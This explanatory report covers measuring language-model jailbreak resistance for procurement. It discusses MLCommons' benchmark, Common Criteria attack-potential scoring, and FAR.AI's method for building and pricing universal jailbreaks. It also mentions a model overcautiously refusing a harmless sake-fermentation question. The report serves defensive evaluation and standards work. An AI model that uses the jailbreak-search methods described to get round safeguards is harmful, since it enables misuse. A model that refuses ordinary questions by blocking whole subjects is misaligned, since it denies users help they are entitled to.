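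Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety filters. The open-weight setup is fairly close to what a motivated attacker would face, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But if a company plans to run an open-weight model behind filters, the published score is for a different system from the one it will deploy.

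The index is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. This is helpful in a ranking, because a model that refuses everything cannot come first on refusals alone, but it is less helpful in a requirement. If refusals counted double, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 85.3. A model that refuses 85% and answers 86% would get the same score, although it lets through more than seven times as many harmful requests. A buyer would do better to set a separate limit on each rate.

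Published scores can also go out of date without a new model version. The biosecurity organization SecureBio repeatedly runs the same 542 biology prompts on a range of models. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most scores stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Buyers of a hosted product therefore need to know when a test was run as well as which model was tested.

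### Citing a benchmark in a requirement

For a product built on an open-weight model, a buyer could write something like this, where the numbers are again only illustrations:

1. Version 4.1, at default settings and with the filters in force on 1 March, shall give violating responses to at most 5% of the attacked prompts in MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, as scored by that version's judge.
2. It shall give violating responses to at most 10% of the attacked prompts in any one attack category.
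3. An independent tester shall run the benchmark no more than 30 days before delivery, and shall keep the prompts, responses, timestamps and judge settings for an auditor.

Much of this approach's appeal is that the text can be short. Naming the benchmark and its version fixes the attacker's goals and access, the budget of one prompt per attempt, the definition of success and the coverage. The buyer only has to add the system under test, the limits and a rule for dealing with chance. Goel and colleagues recommend keeping the records in the third item, among others, for auditors.

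The limits apply to the violation rate under attack because a limit on the resilience gap alone could favor less safe products. Suppose product A gives unsafe responses to 2% of plain prompts and 10% of attacked ones, while product B gives them to 25% and 27%. With a maximum gap of five points, B would pass and A would fail, although B is far less safe in both conditions. The gap is more useful for diagnosis, because a large gap suggests that the model usually recognizes harmful requests but misses them when they are disguised.

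Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by using safety grades alongside the gap, and suggest that companies set a maximum gap for each hazard before release. That would suit a buyer who cares much more about weapons than about defamation. But with 24 goals per hazard, a single response changes a system's plain-prompt rate by more than four percentage points, so a product could pass or fail by luck. Maple and colleagues don't publish results by hazard for individual systems because they cannot yet give proper margins of error. They also withhold each system's results by attack category, so the buyer in the example would need MLCommons' cooperation to check the second item.

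The version number matters because scores from different versions aren't comparable. The average gap for text models fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but MLCommons changed the systems, goals, attacks and judge between versions, so a supplier could not cite the drop as evidence that the industry had become safer.

### Keeping the attacks secret

MLCommons publishes its methods, its scoring rules and its judge's error rates. It withholds the identity of the attacks, the altered prompts, the code and the models that make up the judge, because the prompts could help real attackers and because developers could game the test. A developer could train a model to refuse the exact test prompts, or tune its answers to suit the judge, which would improve the score without making the model harder to jailbreak. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a project that found that most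 public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity". Gray Swan also keeps its test items private.

JailbreakBench took the opposite position, and there is a good case for it. When the attacks are public, anyone can check their quality. With a secret set, an outsider cannot tell a robust system from a weak attack, or find errors that the organizers missed. Maple and colleagues reported two problems themselves. They left one attack out of the results because the judge could not handle it properly. They also discovered after the test that a version of one tested model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped write the prompts for an attack, and that they had used the same model to choose attack settings, so its gap may be overstated. They deserve credit for disclosing this, since no outsider could have discovered it.

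Employees of Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft helped write the paper, and two of the eight tested models are Google's. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but a losing bidder in a large procurement might reasonably ask for more than the organizers' assurances. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorized auditors and researchers, and a member organization has reviewed the attack code. For a contract, the buyer could ask for a reviewer who neither sells models nor belongs to MLCommons.

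The attack set is harder to keep secret when testing a hosted product, because the supplier's servers receive every test prompt. This is one reason version 1.0 covers only open-weight models, which MLCommons can test while controlling who keeps the data. The buyer could forbid the supplier to store test traffic or train on it, but compliance is difficult to verify. Alternatively, the tester could replace part of the attack set every year. Scores from different years would then not be directly comparable unless the tester ran the old and new sets on the same systems to measure the change in difficulty.

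## How security certification grades attackers by effort

Security certification specifies the attacker's abilities and lets the evaluator try any attack, whereas a standard test sets the attacks in advance. The product fails certification if an attacker with those abilities could carry out a successful attack.

The main example is the Common Criteria, an international standard since 1999 for evaluating products such as operating systems, firewalls and smartcards. It consists of the criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) and a method for evaluators (ISO/IEC 18045). New editions of both came out in May 2026.

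### What a certificate covers

The vendor writes a security target, which names the product's version and configuration, the threats it should withstand and the security claims to check. A private laboratory then evaluates the product against that document, as *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Many security targets follow a protection profile, a shared set of requirements for one type of product.

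Buyers often read too much into a certification result. In the interview *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina, who studies certificates at Masaryk University, explains that "meets the criteria" means the criteria the vendor claimed, within a defined scope. In the new edition of the criteria, ISO/IEC (2026) similarly warn that a laboratory's evaluation of a product is meaningful only in light of the properties evaluated and the methods used.

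A security target for a language model could specify several things that "robust to jailbreaks" leaves undefined, including the system under test, the harm and the attacker's access. The evaluation method would then provide a way to grade the attacker.

### Five factors and five levels

Attack potential is a score for how much an attack demands of the attacker. The evaluator rates five factors and adds up the points:

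- Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.
- Expertise is general skill. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and how to devise new attacks.
- Knowledge of the product ranges from what anyone can find on the internet to secrets that only a few of the developer's employees know.
- Window of opportunity is the amount of access the attack needs, in time and in copies of the product, and whether the attacker risks detection.
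- Equipment ranges from ordinary computers and simple scripts to tools that someone has to build specially.

These are the points in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022):

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; two, three, four, five and six months 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 respectively; longer 19 |
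| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is impossible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

According to Common Criteria, the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology, and evaluators may choose values in between. The 2026 edition of the method (ISO/IEC, 2026) made the annex on vulnerability assessment, previously guidance, a binding part of the standard. Its list of main changes mentions terminology and evaluators' tasks but no new point values.

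The total determines which vulnerability analysis levels, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the product can still meet. The last column below, derived from the points table, shows how long a single expert would have to spend on the attack if the other three factors scored zero.

| Points | Attack potential needed | Highest level still met | Time for one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | Up to two weeks |
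| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 | Over two weeks, up to two months |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 | Over two months, up to four |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 | Over four months, up to six |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 | Over six months |

The result depends on the successful attack that takes the least effort. If a vendor claims AVA_VAN.5 and an evaluator finds an attack rated at 21 points, the product fails, even if every other attack would take years. Under this rule, many failed attacks cannot offset one reliable jailbreak, as they can in an average success rate.

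Under this rule, a product can pass AVA_VAN.3 even if the evaluator has found a way to break it, as long as the attack scores at least 14 points. The Swedish certification body CSEC explains in *Scheme Note 22* (2022) that evaluators also need not determine whether someone could exploit a weakness that demands more than the stated attack potential. Products can therefore be certified even if every product can be broken.

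The levels also differ in how thoroughly the evaluator searches for flaws. For the lowest two, the evaluator should know about flaws reported in public bulletins and mailing lists. From AVA_VAN.3 upward, the search should include conference papers and university theses. At the top two levels, the evaluator must also plan in advance how to examine the product's design documents.

### Scoring a jailbreak

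Suppose two people with experience testing language models spend three weeks attacking a hosted chatbot through its public app. The developer has given them a confidential description of its filters. They write a program that sends and sorts their attempts, and the developer closes six of their accounts. They eventually find a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that works on at least 40 of 50 attacker goals about dangerous pathogens.

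| Factor | What the evaluator knows | Points | Range | Judgment call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks, from the testers' log | 4 | 4 | No, if the log is accurate |
| Expertise | Experienced testers who devised a new attack | 3 | 3–6 | Yes: proficient or expert? |
| Knowledge of the product | They had a confidential description of the filters | 0 | 0–3 | Yes: did the attack depend on it? |
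| Window of opportunity | Three weeks of access, six closed accounts | 4 | 0–4 | Yes: did detection hinder them? |
| Equipment | A laptop and a program they wrote | 0 | 0–4 | Yes: simple script or specialized tool? |
| Total | | 11 | 7–21 | |

With 11 points, the attack requires Enhanced-Basic potential, so the chatbot could still meet AVA_VAN.2. If the evaluator chooses the higher score on every judgment call, the total is 21 and the chatbot could meet AVA_VAN.4. If the evaluator always chooses the lower score, the total is 7 and the chatbot meets no level. A buyer and a supplier could therefore agree on every fact about this jailbreak and still disagree about whether the product passes.

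The window of opportunity is especially hard to score for language models because the definitions suit hardware better. A failed attack on a chip may destroy it, so the number of chips an attacker can obtain matters. Having an account closed is a similar loss if the developer checks identity documents before opening another, but it only sets the attacker back a few minutes if a new email address is enough.

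Limited evidence shows how much people's scores differ in practice. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares eight assessments of one jailbreak under a different scoring system. The scores for attacker skill were fairly close, ranging from 5 to 7, while those for loss of availability ranged from 1 to 4. Even small differences can matter in the Common Criteria table, where moving from "proficient" to "expert" adds three points and the Enhanced-Basic band is only four points wide.

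Even the score in the method's own worked example is hard to reproduce. An attacker at a terminal guesses four-digit pass numbers, of which the system's rules allow 5,026. At 60 guesses an hour, a successful attack takes about 42 hours on average. The Common Criteria give this attack a total of 1 point. The table gives that total for up to a week's work by a layman with unlimited access, but the example describes the access as "easy", which adds a point. Under a strict reading, 42 hours at the terminal is too long for "easy" and should count as "moderate", which would bring the total to 5. The attack takes so little effort that the discrepancy doesn't affect the verdict, but a similar one near a boundary would.

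To limit such disagreements, evaluators must document their estimates and reasons, which the certification body can then challenge. Industry and government groups also write guides for particular technologies, such as the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). Another guide, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, treats access to samples as a factor separate from the window of opportunity. A guide for language models could similarly settle how to count closed accounts, so that each laboratory doesn't have to decide for itself.

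### Checking features and buying hours

Some security tests don't measure how hard a product is to break. For example, FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. A laboratory checks the module against a list of requirements for one of four security levels. One requirement is that the module tests itself before use. Bakhtina tells Zorz that the result applies only to the module within its defined boundary, so a buyer can't use it to judge the application around the module.

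Two laboratories using this approach should usually reach the same verdict, because most of the requirements concern features they can inspect. The language model equivalent would be a list of required filters, logs and access checks. Such a list can supplement a test of resistance but can't replace it, since a useless filter would also pass inspection.

In ordinary penetration testing, the customer hires people to attack a system and agrees with them on the scope and hours. The contract might cover one web application for ten working days and rule out attacks on employees. This makes the cost predictable, and the customer gets a list of weaknesses to repair. But the test usually has no pass mark, and the list depends heavily on who did the testing. If one team finds a flaw in ten days and a later team finds nothing, the customer can't tell from the hours alone whether the product improved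 or the second team was weaker.

The European standard *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) combines elements of penetration testing and certification. It defines the evaluators' skill levels, gives a work estimate for each task and includes a method for calculating attack potential.

### Known weaknesses of certification

Fixed-time evaluation is partly a response to the complaint that certification costs too much and takes too long. It makes the price and completion date easier to plan, but a laboratory with a few weeks can't observe a six-month attack, so it has to estimate the remaining effort. The full Common Criteria method also allows evaluators to estimate the effort of exploiting a weakness, but the result depends more on their estimates when they have less time.

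A certificate also covers a single version of the product at one point in time. In a 2024 analysis, Bakhtina's team found that about six in ten of the vulnerabilities it matched to certified products other than smartcards became public after the certification date. Buyers therefore need to look for later discoveries, though the figure doesn't measure what share of certified products had vulnerabilities. The other four in ten were already public by the certification date. Evaluators may have missed some of these, and others may have been outside the certified configuration.

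The certification bodies have procedures for this problem. Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists rules for "assurance continuity", under which a vendor can apply for maintenance of a certificate, re-evaluation or re-assessment. CSEC also asks evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if at least 30 days have passed before the final review. The assurance continuity rules help only if vendors use them, and a vendor that updates its product every week would have to apply constantly.

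Vendors may write narrow security targets, since they choose what to claim. A product could earn a certificate for its login system even though the part that worries the buyer is out of scope. Protection profiles reduce this problem, because a buyer can insist on one that the vendor didn't write alone. The evaluation method also excludes some attacks, such as those that rely on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm, although a national scheme can arrange a separate assessment of the algorithm.

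The most serious objection is that attackers sometimes break products that passed at a high level. *sec-certs* (2023), a large automated analysis of Common Criteria certificates, gives ROCA as an example. ROCA was a flaw in how a widely used software library for security chips generated encryption keys, and it let attackers work out some private keys from the public ones. Some of the affected products were certified at high assurance levels, which require more thorough evaluation. *sec-certs* also mentions Minerva and TPM-Fail, two later key-recovery attacks on certified products.

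Defenders of certification can reply that a certificate never guaranteed the absence of flaws. *sec-certs* also identified security requirements that are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, so parts of the process may well be useful. But this is only a correlation, and vendors that accept stricter requirements may simply build better products. ROCA gives buyers a reason to require a repair plan even when a product's certificate is excellent.

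### What carries over to language models

The basic structure carries over well to language models. A buyer can require a written target, name the configuration, state the attacker's abilities and base the result on the successful attack that takes the least effort. The points table fits less well because most jailbreaks of hosted models need only public information, ordinary equipment and an account, so nearly the whole score has to come from time and expertise. To meet AVA_VAN.5, a model might have to resist an expert for more than six months. The old public jailbreak that FAR.AI used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 15 minutes and would score between 0 and 3.

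Even the time factor is ambiguous when many people work at once. Suppose that a jailbreak takes 3,000 hours of work. Twenty people working full time could finish in under four weeks, which scores 4, while one person would need about a year and a half, which scores 19. Developers who report their testing in total hours therefore can't convert the figure into points without also stating how many people took part. (How to measure the cost of a jailbreak in hours, money or computation is a separate question.)

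Four features of language models cause further trouble.

When a vendor changes ordinary software, an evaluator can often see which code changed and concentrate on that. Retesting only part of the product is harder to justify for a language model, because further training can change its behavior on subjects the developer didn't mean to affect. If updates are frequent, a practical compromise would be to run a short, repeatable set of tests after each one and a full evaluation at longer intervals.

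Because a language model's outputs are random, the same jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The pass-number example scores the average time until a guess succeeds, which suggests scoring jailbreaks the same way. An attacker who makes one attempt a minute needs less than two hours on average if 1% of attempts succeed, and about 17 hours if 0.1% do. Both times are under a day and score 0, so reducing a jailbreak's success rate from 100% to 0.1% would add nothing to the score for elapsed time. It could still raise the total score if the developer detects repeated attempts and can keep the attacker from coming back.

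**Attacks that spread as text.** Repeating a published jailbreak often only requires pasting it, whereas repeating a published attack on a smartcard may still require a card, laboratory equipment and the skill to use it. If the testers in the example published their jailbreak, a layman could use it the same day with no special knowledge or equipment, and the score would fall from 11 to 0. Common Criteria scoring accounts for freely available tools that can reduce the expertise an attack needs, but for jailbreaks this is likely to be the normal case. A requirement should therefore score discovering a jailbreak separately from reusing it. The reuse score will usually be close to zero, so how quickly the developer repairs a published jailbreak matters at least as much as the discovery score.

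Language models have no catalogue of vulnerabilities as widely accepted as those for ordinary software. ISO/IEC (2012) explains how software evaluators can use two of those catalogues, the Common Weakness Enumeration and the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification, to decide which potential flaws to investigate. For language models, MLCommons has classified jailbreaks, but only those that consist of a single text prompt. Two competent evaluators may therefore test for different vulnerabilities, so a certificate would have to state which techniques they tried.

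Standards bodies have begun to adapt the method to machine learning. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), the working group responsible for the Common Criteria standards, reported in March that it was developing an attack potential table for image recognition based on deep learning. The group intends the table for applications like face recognition and autonomous driving, but says it may also be used in other fields. Its project list also includes an extension of the criteria and the evaluation method to AI functions in general. Until language models have their own table, a buyer who wants to use attack potential will have to write the missing definitions into the contract, including what counts as an expert in jailbreaking and how many points a closed account is worth.

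## The case for a minimum cost of attack

A requirement can also state directly how much money, computation or expert time an attack must take, instead of converting effort into certification points. Supporters accept that an attacker with enough resources can nearly always beat a safeguard, and they want the requirement to set the minimum needed. Safe ratings work on the same principle. One common rating means that a safe's door resisted a specified set of tools for 30 minutes.

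Some developers already describe their aims this way. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI writes that universal jailbreaks probably exist for every model, and that it wants attackers to have to spend considerable time and effort to find them. It defines these as jailbreaks that work across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each, but gives no numerical cut-off. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is blunter: "Every frontier AI model has a price to break."

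*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies at once and the other on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues want testers to measure the work factor, security engineers' term for the computation needed to break a system. They argue that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than aim for perfect robustness.

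A buyer can compare the price of an attack with an attacker's budget, which is hard to do with a percentage. Almost anyone could afford a $300 jailbreak, while a criminal with $3 million to spend could hire human experts instead. The lowest jailbreak price among capable models matters most to the public, because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

### How FAR.AI searches for jailbreaks

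The most detailed attempt to price jailbreaks is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, the nonprofit that jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions that make a model more likely to comply, 17 ways of transforming the content and 6 follow-up messages. These combine into over 100 million valid variants. The team drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

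The 360 attacker goals cover five domains, with 72 each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are technical requests, reviewed by outside experts, for information that is dangerous in itself, and half state a harmful purpose more openly. The models recognized nearly all of them as harmful. Even when Timm and colleagues asked each question ten times in plain form, Grok 4.5 complied with only 15 of the 360, and the other three main models each complied with at most one.

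Running every variant on every goal would take 540,000 attempts per model, so Timm and colleagues used three stages. A variant first had to work on at least half of eight goals in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. They call a variant that passes the last stage a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

### From a search to a price

The leaderboard's headline price is simple. It is the amount the team spent on a model during the random search, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so an appendix estimates what a careful attacker would spend to find the first. It multiplies four quantities:

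1. The price per attempt is the average cost of sending one prompt and receiving the response.
2. The attempts per candidate depend on screening. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 goals and drops it unless at least 4 succeed. Survivors go on to a total of 103 attempts, which is enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of recognizing the stronger one. If a share *s* of candidates survives the screen, the average is 8 + 95*s*.
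3. The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the sum of all the candidates' chances of passing both steps.
4. A redundancy factor of 1 or more raises the cost if the successful candidates are variations on one idea.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of candidates survive the screen, and the chances of passing across a pool of 1,000 candidates add up to 20. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate and works through 50 candidates, which costs $87.50. A redundancy factor of 2 raises the estimate to $175.

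The redundancy factor is debatable. If an attacker draws at random from a fixed pool, the expected number of draws depends only on how many candidates work, not on how similar they are. The factor may help show how many separate weaknesses a model has, but it doesn't add to this attacker's effort.

When the search finds nothing, the sum in the third step is close to zero and the estimated cost approaches infinity. Timm and colleagues then replace the sum with about 3, following a statistical rule of thumb. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn candidates works, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 1,000 of the whole pool work. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 candidates on average. The published bound is $14,200.

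Timm and colleagues describe this as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, but it is a lower bound on the average cost. If 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 tries, at less than a third of the average cost.

The $14,200 figure is also puzzling because it is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, even though prices differ between models. It is also the same whether an attacker screens candidates or puts every candidate through all 103 attempts, although screening should cut the work to about 8 attempts per candidate when hardly any survive the screen. Timm and colleagues don't explain why the figures match. If the bound assumes 103 attempts throughout, the equivalent for an attacker who screens would be roughly $1,100. That is still more than $581, the highest cost they estimated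 for such an attacker where the search succeeded, but well below the $5,000 above which they call a safeguard strong.

### What the search found

Timm and colleagues tested the models in two rounds, in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July. The counts below include only variants that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random variants | Universal, of 500 expert variants | Average cost per universal jailbreak | Estimated cost of the first, by domain |
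|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206; biology over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581; biology over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded none. The gap between the two pairs of models is too large for any reasonable change to the formula to remove. The ranking stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the screening and the other settings.

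The dollar amounts are much less stable than the ranking. For an attacker who skips screening, the estimates for Gemini rise to between $1,900 and $6,200 in the four domains where the search succeeded. The choice of formula can also reverse the order of the domains. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to attack by the simple average, at $24, but its most expensive by the appendix's estimate, at $206, leaving aside biology. If a contract required an attack cost of at least $100 in cyber, Grok would fail by the simple average but pass by the appendix's estimate.

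The number of tries an attack takes depends heavily on the attacker's skill. Someone drawing from the random set would need about 16 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and 56 for Gemini, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 for someone drawing from the expert's set of variants.

In its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, FAR.AI asks developers to deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no known or readily discoverable version of these jailbreaks reliably gets operational help in the five domains. FAR.AI based the standard on defenses that other developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it in procurement. But the standard contains no dollar figure, and "reasonable" and "readily discoverable" are open to dispute. A buyer who wanted a price floor would have to add one, perhaps using the leaderboard's bands, in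 which a cost below $500 is weak and one above $5,000 is strong.

### How far to trust the prices

Three automated evaluators judge each response. One checks whether it complies, another whether it addresses the request, and a third whether it contains enough of the harmful content on a checklist for that goal. A response counts as a success only if it passes all three checks. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the evaluators counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. These rates were 2.9% and 28.5% before a second review, which covered only the disagreements between the evaluators and the human labels and so could hardly have raised the error rates.

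The evaluators' misses can push a jailbreak's score below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. If they missed 23.6% of its successes, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of goals would score about 69%. In biology they missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that worked on every goal would score about 67%. This may partly explain why the search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the full explanation, because ten of the expert's variants did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 and Gemini also blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the requests reached the model, so both have working safeguards in biology.

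The evaluators' miss rate for the strongest models is unknown. The human-labeled sample included 200 responses from older Claude and GPT models, but none of them was judged a real jailbreak after the second review, and a miss rate can only be measured on real jailbreaks.

The most important limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attackers, so none of their variants changes in response to what the model does. They excluded adaptive methods because each one needs an expensive search against the live model, but they concede that these methods can work particularly well on the most robust targets. The $14,200 bound therefore applies to a kind of attack that a serious attacker would probably abandon. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave estimates that his team needs weeks to find a universal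 jailbreak in the best-defended models. Two 40-hour weeks from one expert at $100 an hour would cost $8,000, which is less than the bound.

The prices also leave out the work of building the toolkit. FAR.AI acknowledges that they measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with its tools, not what a jailbreak would sell for. Because the prices depend on what developers charge, jailbreaking Grok would cost half as much if SpaceXAI halved the price of using it, even with the same safeguards.

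A developer could also raise the price of attacking its model by blocking whole subjects, because the leaderboard does not measure false refusals. Gleave recalls asking Fable 5 how sake is fermented and being switched to a weaker model because the question counted as biology.

### Measuring computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the cost of an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. For each model and attack, they plot what they call a risk-compute curve, which shows the share of harmful requests that have succeeded at each level of average computation used so far. They summarize the curve by the computation at which half the requests have succeeded.

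They tested ten small models with downloadable weights on 200 requests from HarmBench, allowing at most ten steps per request. One attack applies ready-made templates, another has a second model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and a third uses the target's weights to search for text that makes it comply. These are some of their results, in trillions of operations:

| Model | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Weight-based attack |
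|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| The same, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

With the weight-based attack, the larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much computation to break as the smaller one, but with templates it took less than three times as much. An attacker would choose the templates, so a minimum-cost requirement should use the template figure of 22.8. The extra safety training on Qwen3 raised the computation needed for the least demanding attack by only about 16%, and it made the weight-based attack succeed more often. The computation needed also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm on a single model. With the extra training, cybercrime took much less computation to unlock than harassment, so a single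 average would overstate the protection against cybercrime.

"Not reached" means only that ten steps were not enough. The differences in cost between models are useful to researchers, but all of the costs are too small to deter anybody. The weight-based attack took at most ten hours on one graphics processor for all 200 requests, which works out to three minutes per request, or about ten cents at $2 an hour.

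Counting operations makes very different attacks comparable, and the count doesn't change when a developer cuts its prices. But the same number of operations becomes cheaper to buy as hardware improves, so a fixed floor would protect less each year. The count also leaves out human skill and the risk of losing an account. An outsider usually can't calculate the count for a closed model, because the formula requires the number of parameters. Attackers can also do some of the work on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The attacks succeeded on 15% of the requests, far short of half, but took a small fraction of the usual computation.

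Like FAR.AI, Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to a particular defense.

### Measuring expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its own specialists take to get past a model's safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute, Davies (2025) said this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort over the same interval, and adds that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains that the time is for finding a universal jailbreak. It defines this as a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, but gives no numerical cut-off. Protection varied by type of content,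 and Davies gave 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

The newer figures are for cyber misuse. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it received before launch, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

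At $100 an hour, six hours of work costs $600. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 variants worked on either GPT model. The two results are compatible, since the institute's specialists could adapt their attacks and FAR.AI tested after OpenAI had made repairs. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which used over 700,000 hours of graphics processor time. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards on, and none after further repairs. So GPT-5.6 Sol appears to take a great many random variants or a great deal of computation to jailbreak, but fairly few hours of work by specialists with inside access.

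That access makes a large difference to how long an attack takes. For GPT-5.6, the institute could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and see in real time how the filters classified each attempt. For earlier tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave the institute model versions without some guardrails and switched off certain protections so that the rest could be studied separately. Nobody has published how much longer an outsider with the same skill would need.

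A single measured time is also weak evidence. Suppose a team is equally likely to succeed in any hour of work. If it succeeds after six hours, the 95% confidence interval for the true average time runs from about 1.6 to 237 hours. A buyer would need times from several independent teams before relying on a limit such as 40 hours.

The expert hours needed for an attack fall as tools improve. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A specialist who has it may need less time than one who tested the same product in January, and the new figure excludes the months spent inventing the technique. A better set of building blocks or a better search algorithm similarly reduces the dollars and computation needed. A requirement should therefore name the tools that testers may use and set a date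 for measuring the cost again.

The hours reported so far would also add little to an attack's score in security certification, where any attack that takes a day or less gets zero points for elapsed time.

### The cost of finding a jailbreak and the cost of copying it

All of these figures are discovery costs. For someone who copies a published jailbreak, the reuse cost may be only a few minutes and the price of an account. FAR.AI incurred only the reuse cost when it broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because somebody had already posted the jailbreak. Groups that train their members in jailbreaking, as Boko Haram does, can also share jailbreaks privately.

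The average cost of a harmful answer is the discovery cost divided by the number of answers people get from the jailbreak, plus the reuse cost. If a jailbreak costs $14,200 to find and the developer blocks it after ten answers, discovery adds $1,420 to the cost of each answer. If people get 10,000 answers first, it adds $1.42. Blocking a jailbreak quickly can therefore raise the average cost more than making it ten times as expensive to find.

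Gleave compares jailbreaks of the best-defended models to undisclosed software flaws. An attacker may be able to use a jailbreak quietly on a few targets, but heavy use attracts attention, and the developer can then update its filters without retraining the model. This argument applies only to hosted models, and it depends on the developer noticing the attacks.

Developers can raise the reuse cost too. Closing accounts currently adds little to it, because people can buy new ones from resellers. Gleave suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 for access to the newest models. Users would lose any unspent part of the deposit if the developer closed their account. If an attacker got 20 harmful answers from each account and lost nearly the whole deposit each time, each answer would cost about $25, even if the jailbreak was free to copy.

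A buyer of a hosted product could combine these ideas in a requirement like this one, with illustrative numbers:

1. In each of the five domains, random search with version 1.0 of FAR.AI's toolkit shall cost at least $10,000 on average per universal jailbreak, with 95% confidence, at the prices in force on 1 March.
2. Five independent experts, each with 40 hours, public tools and ordinary access, shall find no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least 75% of a domain's 72 goals.
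3. A tester who receives a working universal jailbreak shall get no more than 20 harmful answers before losing access, and regaining it shall cost at least $500.

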